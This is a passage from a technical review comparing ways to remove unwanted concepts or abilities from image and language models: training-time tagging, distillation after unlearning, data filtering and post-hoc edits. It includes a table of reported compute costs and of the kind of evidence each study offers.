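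Tagging is therefore a conditioning-level measure applied during pretraining. It suits a hosted service, which can insert the good tag itself. It also preserves the model's knowledge of bad text, which the model may need to recognise or avoid it. Schramowski and colleagues made the same argument for keeping some inappropriate images in an image model's training data.

Distillation after unlearning aims to remove abilities that an edit has only hidden. The developer first edits a model so that it no longer shows an unwanted ability, then trains a new network to copy the edited model's outputs. Because the new network doesn't start from the old weights, it can't directly inherit anything that survived in them without affecting the outputs. It may still learn whatever the outputs reveal, including any unwanted answers the edited model gives during distillation.

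Lee and colleagues tested this kind of distillation in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues describe that study as a proof of concept, which used models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of training to restore the ability. This is a much weaker test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 10,000 steps on models more than ten times the size.

### Costs and evidence

The approaches differ greatly in the resources they require. The table lists the reported figures and the kind of evidence each study offers about the prior.

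| Approach | Computation | Evidence about the prior |
|---|---|---|
| VisualErase | 14 minutes on one H100 processor for a style, plus making the image pairs | Text-free recovery test |
| TILDE | 3 to 5 hours on one A100 processor per concept | Prompted images only |
| Photograph-only image model | 11,432 hours of A100 time | Inspection of the training data |
| Filtered language model | A full training run, plus less than 1 percent for filtering | Knowledge tests before and after further training |

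The photograph model took little time to train for an image generator, compared with about 150,000 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But it was worse at everyday scenes, with an FID of 23.6 compared with 12.5. The filter alone does not explain that gap, because the model trained on 9 million images instead of 600 million.

Filtering the training data adds little work if the developer is going to train a model anyway. If a complaint arrives after training, filtering requires retraining the model, which takes much more compute than an edit. But an edit starts from a model that has already learned the concept, and even if tests fail to recover it, a better test might succeed.

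Researchers can check a filtered model more directly by inspecting its training data and comparing the model with an otherwise similar one trained on the unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They released both kinds of model, so others can also test whether an unlearning method has the same effect as filtering the data out before training.
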